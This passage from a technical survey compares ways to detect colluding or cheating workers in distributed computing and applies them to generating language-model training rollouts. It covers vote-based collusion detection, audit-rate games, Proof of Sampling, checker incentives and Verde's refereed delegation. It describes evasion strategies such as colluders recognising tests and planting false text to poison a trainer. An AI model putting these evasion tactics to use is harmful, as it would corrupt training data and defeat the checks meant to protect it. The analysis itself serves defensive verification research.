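If the two groups always agree with each other but each agrees with the honest group on only 70% of tasks, the limit is (1 + 1 − 0.7 − 0.7)/2, or 30%. Here it is also the exact value, because every disagreement with the honest group must be a shared lie.

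Canon and colleagues tested the method on 560 simulated histories, using records of when real volunteers' machines had been available. In most cases, the estimates settled within half a day of simulated time. But when the colluders lied on only 1% of tasks, the method estimated their collusion at zero. The estimates also did not settle when only 2% of workers colluded and they lied half the time.

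Canon, Jeannot and Weissman (2010), in *A Scheduling Algorithm for Defeating Collusion*, use these estimates to decide when to accept a result. After each result arrives, the coordinator calculates how likely it is that the workers who returned matching results colluded. A match between two workers in the honest group is strong evidence that the result is correct. If the matching workers are suspected colluders, the coordinator may need to send another replica. It accepts a result when the estimated probability that it is correct, minus one standard deviation, exceeds a threshold such as 95%.

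In 390 simulated runs, most with 2,000 workers, this method usually accepted fewer wrong results and used less computing than a SETI@home-style quorum. Part of the reduction in computing came from the choice of quorum, which started with four replicas and required three to match, while the new method could stop at two.

Colluders did best against the new method when they split into small groups and lied only some of the time. When 40% of workers colluded in more than five groups and lied a quarter of the time, the method accepted more wrong results than the quorum did. Banning such workers also loses useful work, because most of the results they return are correct.

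### When colluders are the majority

Esmaeili and Mtibaa designed SERENE for networks in which colluders may outnumber honest workers. The coordinator keeps a few finished tasks and occasionally sends one of them to three workers that haven't seen it. If at least two workers have returned the same result and it differs from the recorded majority, the coordinator concludes that somebody is colluding. This can expose a lie that three colluders all agreed on, which counting votes against each worker would miss.

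The coordinator must then find out which side is honest. It sends out new tasks until every pair of workers has eight tasks in common, then divides the workers into two groups by how often they agree. It then looks for tasks on which members of both groups returned the same result. It treats these results as correct, because colluders and honest workers agree only when the colluders aren't lying.

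The coordinator then uses these tasks as tests, giving each one to three workers from the same group that haven't seen it. If the group consists of colluders, they will think they control the vote and will sometimes lie, and the coordinator will catch them by comparing their answers with the known results.

Esmaeili and Mtibaa simulated 20 workers and varied the share who colluded from 10% to 90%. SERENE detected collusion with at least 98% accuracy. In identifying individual colluders, it scored above 80% on a measure that combines missed colluders and false accusations. Staab and Engel's method failed completely once colluders were the majority. With fewer colluders, the comparison was less fair to their method, because each pair of workers shared at most 12 tasks, while Staab and Engel needed about 60 for colluders of this kind.

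SERENE needs at least two honest workers. It also needs colluders that sometimes tell the truth, because if they never agreed with honest workers, the coordinator would have no tests. At least one colluder has already seen each test, since a task becomes a test when a colluder and an honest worker agree on it. If colluders shared lists of the tasks they had received, they could recognise every test and answer it honestly.

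### How often to audit

A coordinator can also deter cheating without identifying colluders, by auditing some results and penalizing workers whose results are false. Let R be the reward for a rollout, C the cost a worker saves by cheating, S the penalty and p the probability of an audit. An honest worker earns R − C. A cheat earns R if the coordinator doesn't audit the result and loses S if it does, so on average it earns

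(1 − p)R − pS

Honesty pays better when

p > C / (R + S)

Suppose a rollout costs 10 cents to generate, the reward is 12 cents and the penalty is 88 cents. The coordinator then has to audit more than 10% of rollouts, because 10/(12 + 88) is 0.1. The table shows how this minimum changes with the worker's motives and the size of the penalty.

| Case | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| Cheat saves the full 10 cents, penalty of 88 cents | 10% |
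| Same, but no penalty beyond the lost reward | 83% |
| Cheat uses a smaller model and saves 6.5 cents, penalty of 88 cents | 6.5% |
| Cheat saves 10 cents and would gain another $1 from planting false text, but only if the audit misses it | 55% |
| Same, but the cheat keeps the $1 even if the coordinator catches it | No rate is high enough |

The last row could describe a poisoning attack on a trainer that uses rollouts before auditing them. To deter this attack, the coordinator must finish the audit before training on the rollout or set a penalty larger than the attacker's gain.

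The coordinator must also be able to collect the penalty. If a worker falsifies 1,000 rollouts before the first audit finishes, and the coordinator audits 10% of them, about 100 will fail and the worker will owe $88. Unless the worker has deposited at least that much, it could abandon its account and return under another name.

Mistaken penalties make honest work less profitable. If 1% of audits wrongly fail an honest rollout, an honest worker loses an average of 0.1 cents per rollout at the 10% audit rate, or 5% of its 2-cent profit. Too narrow a tolerance could therefore drive away honest workers with unusual hardware.

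### Audits when workers collude

Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro (2013), in *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion*, analyse the same choice as a game. Their coordinator audits either all the replicas of a task or none. If it doesn't audit, it accepts the majority result. Colluding workers either lie together or do the work once and share the result.

Under these assumptions, groups are easier to deter from lying than single workers. Suppose the coordinator pays everyone whenever it doesn't audit. A group of k workers that does the work honestly pays the cost C once and collects k rewards, but if it lies and the coordinator catches it, every member pays the penalty. Honest work is therefore more profitable when the audit rate p exceeds C/(k(R + S)). With the 88-cent penalty above, a group of four needs an audit rate of only 2.5%, though the payer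 still buys three extra copies of the same calculation.

A coordinator can avoid paying for copies by sending each task to one worker. Fernández Anta and colleagues found that this was the best choice for a company that buys computing power, if it required every result to be correct and could choose only the number of workers. The company might then have to audit often. If it could instead choose only the penalty, or only the cost of the task, the best arrangement depended on the other costs and payments.

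Their model fits re-scoring in one respect, because it assumes that checking a result takes less work than producing it. But it covers only workers that want to maximize their earnings, so it leaves out accidental errors and people willing to lose money to damage the model being trained.

### Proof of Sampling

If the coordinator has no trusted machine for audits, it can occasionally send a task to a second worker. *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) proposes this for networks that sell access to language models. A randomly chosen worker returns its output. With probability p, the network then gives the same prompt and sampler seed to another randomly chosen worker. If their outputs match, both receive the reward. If the outputs differ, the rest of the network votes on who was dishonest, and whoever is voted dishonest pays a penalty.

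The second worker may also be a colluder. If one party controls a share r of the network, a false result meets an honest check with probability p(1 − r) instead of p. The condition becomes

p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S))

With the same costs as before, the network must duplicate more than 12.5% of tasks if r is 20%, and more than 20% of tasks if r is 50%. Both are far less than the 100% extra work of a quorum of two, because the penalty provides most of the deterrence.

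Under these assumptions, Zhang and Wang prove that universal honesty is the only stable outcome without randomized strategies. The result depends on knowing an upper limit for r, which is difficult when one person can register many accounts. It also depends on honest outputs always matching, so the proposed network uses arithmetic that gives the same answer on every machine. If honest outputs sometimes differed, the network would have to hold votes on disputes in which nobody had cheated.

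The vote is another weak point because it needs two-thirds of the network to agree, and voters can't judge a disputed output without repeating or checking the calculation. Zhang and Wang expect such votes to be rare because rational workers won't cheat, but a malicious worker could start disputes to waste other people's computing power.

### Checkers that stop checking

Paying other workers to check rollouts can create a problem called the verifier's dilemma. If the penalties work, nobody cheats. A checker that expects every rollout to be honestly generated can then report "pass" without looking, which saves compute and is nearly always correct. Once enough checkers do this, cheating becomes profitable again.

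*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) states a theorem about checkers who can report only "pass" or "fail". If honest work always passes and checking costs something, no system of payments can produce a stable outcome in which both the workers and the checkers are always honest. Rewards for catching cheats don't solve the problem, because checking pays only when enough rollouts are false. If a check costs 0.4 cents and the reward for finding a false rollout is 40 cents, more than 1% of rollouts must be false, or about 41 in a batch of 4,096.

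A coordinator that does its own audits avoids the dilemma because it doesn't need to be paid to audit honestly. Proof of Sampling avoids it by requiring the second worker to return the full output, which means generating the whole rollout again.

Another solution is for the coordinator to plant harmless marks, called flags, in some of the work, so that checkers have something to find even when nobody cheats. Zhao and colleagues combine flags with peer prediction, a way of paying people for honest reports when nobody can verify the truth directly. Several checkers separately examine the same work and report whether it is honest, dishonest or contains a particular flag. Their payments depend on how their reports compare.

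Suppose 20% of rollouts should be flagged, and two checkers each earn 2 cents when their reports match and lose 10 cents when they differ. Each check costs the checker 1 cent. If both check honestly and never make mistakes, each gains 1 cent per rollout after costs. If one always reports "no flag" without looking, it matches an honest partner 80% of the time and loses an average of 0.4 cents per rollout. Always reporting a flag loses more.

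These payments work only if the other checker is honest. Two checkers that agree to report "no flag" every time earn 2 cents each without doing any work. To tolerate some collusion, Zhao and colleagues choose payments that make the gap between honest and dishonest earnings as large as possible relative to the payments themselves. This helps when a few of many checkers collude, but it does not help when all the checkers of a rollout collude. The flags must also be impossible to spot without running the model, or checkers will look only for the flags.

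### Refereed delegation

A quorum counts matching results, so several workers who return the same false result can outvote an honest one. In refereed delegation, a referee settles disagreements by checking the calculation, so it accepts the correct result even if only one worker returned it. The coordinator can be the referee, even if it lacks the computing power to repeat the whole task.

The method uses the fact that if two workers start from the same state and end with different results, there must be a first step at which they had the same inputs but got different outputs. At least one of them made a mistake or lied at that step. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, apply this to machine learning, mainly to training. For a training run of 8,000 steps, the procedure could work as follows:

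1. Each of two workers sends a hash of its final weights and other training state. If the hashes match, there is no dispute, and the coordinator accepts the result.
2. If they differ, each worker sends hashes of 20 checkpoints that it saved at regular intervals. The referee finds the first checkpoint that doesn't match, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
3. The workers repeat those 400 steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 20 steps. They repeat those 20 to find the first step on which they disagree.
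4. Each worker sends a hash for every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The hash covers the operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first hash that differs.
5. The referee recomputes that one operation from the inputs both workers agreed on, and rejects any worker whose output is wrong.

The workers can't change their account halfway through, because each checkpoint hash is calculated from the hashes of the operations that produced it. In this example, they repeat about 5% of the training during a dispute. With 100 checkpoints at each stage, they would repeat only about 1%, but the checkpoints for a model with 8 billion parameters would need a few terabytes of storage instead of a few hundred gigabytes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

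Refereed delegation protects much better than a quorum against colluders that always lie. If 60% of workers collude this way, a coordinator that waits for five matching results accepts a false result on 73% of tasks. With five replicas and a referee, the coordinator accepts the correct result unless all five replicas go to colluders, which happens on 7.8% of tasks.

More careful colluders lie only when they hold every replica of a task. This causes no disputes, so the referee never checks their results. With two replicas and 20% of workers colluding, the coordinator still accepts lies on 4% of tasks. It could reduce this risk by auditing some of the results on which all workers agree. If several colluders return different lies and no honest worker takes part, the referee can reject all but one of the lies and accepts the one that remains.

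### Why the referee needs identical bits

The search assumes that honest workers produce identical bits. Suppose two honest workers use an A100 and an H100, which add numbers in different orders. Their results may differ in the last digit at the first matrix multiplication. The search will stop there, and the referee will recompute that operation on its own machine. The referee's result can match at most one of the two, so at least one honest worker will be rejected. If a worker did cheat in a later operation, the search may never reach it.

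Arun and colleagues built RepOps to prevent this. It fixes the order of addition for each operation, so different GPUs return the same bits. Matrix multiplications with dimensions above 1,024 took less than 30% longer with RepOps than with ordinary PyTorch. Training and inference each took about 60% longer for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on an A100.

Two replicas that each take 1.6 times the usual computing use 3.2 times as much as one ordinary run, not counting any disputes. That is more than re-scoring takes, but far less than a cryptographic proof that the calculation was correct. Arun and colleagues estimate that such proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the program itself. For a model with only 125 million parameters, proving a single pass took over a minute.

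### When most workers are dishonest

Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues (2026) prove in *Supervised Distributed Computing* that a network can work with any share of dishonest workers below 100%, provided honest workers can check a result with little computation. A reliable supervisor assigns workers to each task one after another. Each honest worker first checks some of the earlier workers' results, and does the task itself only if it finds no correct one.

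The network needs one honest worker per task instead of an honest majority. If 90% of workers are dishonest, the chance that 44 randomly chosen workers include no honest one is just under 1%. Assigning this many workers duplicates little honest work, because most of the honest ones only have to check a result. In a large network, the average number of honest workers that execute each task approaches one.

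The proof assumes that there is a reliable check that takes little compute. It also assumes that honest workers run this check, so it leaves the verifier's dilemma unsolved. The supervisor, the source of the input and the machine that collects the final results must also be reliable.

Re-scoring could serve as the low-compute check for rollouts, at least for text the model generated. But the scheme saves the most work when tasks depend on one another and workers can check results before passing them on. Rollouts are independent, and each goes straight to the trainer. The trainer would therefore have to identify the correct version of every rollout itself, doing much the same checks as a coordinator that re-scores everything.

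### Which results cover language models

The evidence for these defences comes mostly from simulations and mathematical proofs. The table shows what each study tested or proved and how closely it relates to rollouts.

| Method | Evidence from the original work | Connection to rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Voting records (Silaghi and colleagues, Staab and Engel, Canon and colleagues, SERENE) | Simulations of tasks with one correct result | By argument only |
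| Audit game (Fernández Anta and colleagues) | Mathematical analysis | By argument only |
| Proof of Sampling | Mathematical analysis | Zhang and Wang designed it for language-model inference |
| Flags and peer prediction (Zhao and colleagues) | Mathematical analysis and a numerical example for checking training | By argument only |
| Verde and RepOps | Measurements on language models, including the speed of inference | Arun and colleagues state that the dispute procedure extends to inference |
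| Supervised computing (Augustine and colleagues) | Mathematical proof | By argument only |

Voting records should help detect collusion on rollouts if honest replicas match exactly. Collecting the data would not take long, at least for the method that counts votes against each worker. If 100 workers ran three replicas of each of 4,096 rollouts, each worker would complete about 123 tasks in one step, four times as many as Silaghi and colleagues required.

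Rounding differences could, however, lead the coordinator to accuse honest workers of collusion. Suppose 4 of 100 workers use an L40S and the rest use an A100. If the two GPUs often produce different text, the L40S workers will agree with one another and disagree with everyone else, just as colluders would. A clustering program would put them in a small group, and the coordinator would treat them as suspects. To avoid this, the coordinator would need software that produces the same results on all the GPUs, or a separate record for each group of GPUs that round the same way.

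SERENE sends old tasks to new workers, so those workers would need to download the old weights. Colluders would be able to tell from the download request that the task was a test. The coordinator could avoid both problems by reusing tasks only within the same training step.

Verde's search could be simpler for a rollout than for a training run, because both workers have already returned their text. Suppose their tokens first differ at position 6,201. The first incorrect operation must be at or before that position, and may be much earlier, because a wrong intermediate value may not change a token until many positions later. If both workers have the same logits at position 6,201, only their sampling differs, and the referee can check it by repeating the random draw from the shared seed. If the difference is in a tool's output instead, the referee has to run the tool again, which may be impossible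 for a live website.

A coordinator with a suitable GPU could re-score the whole text instead of searching for one operation. Refereed delegation is more useful when the referee can't run the model, for example when it is a program on a blockchain.
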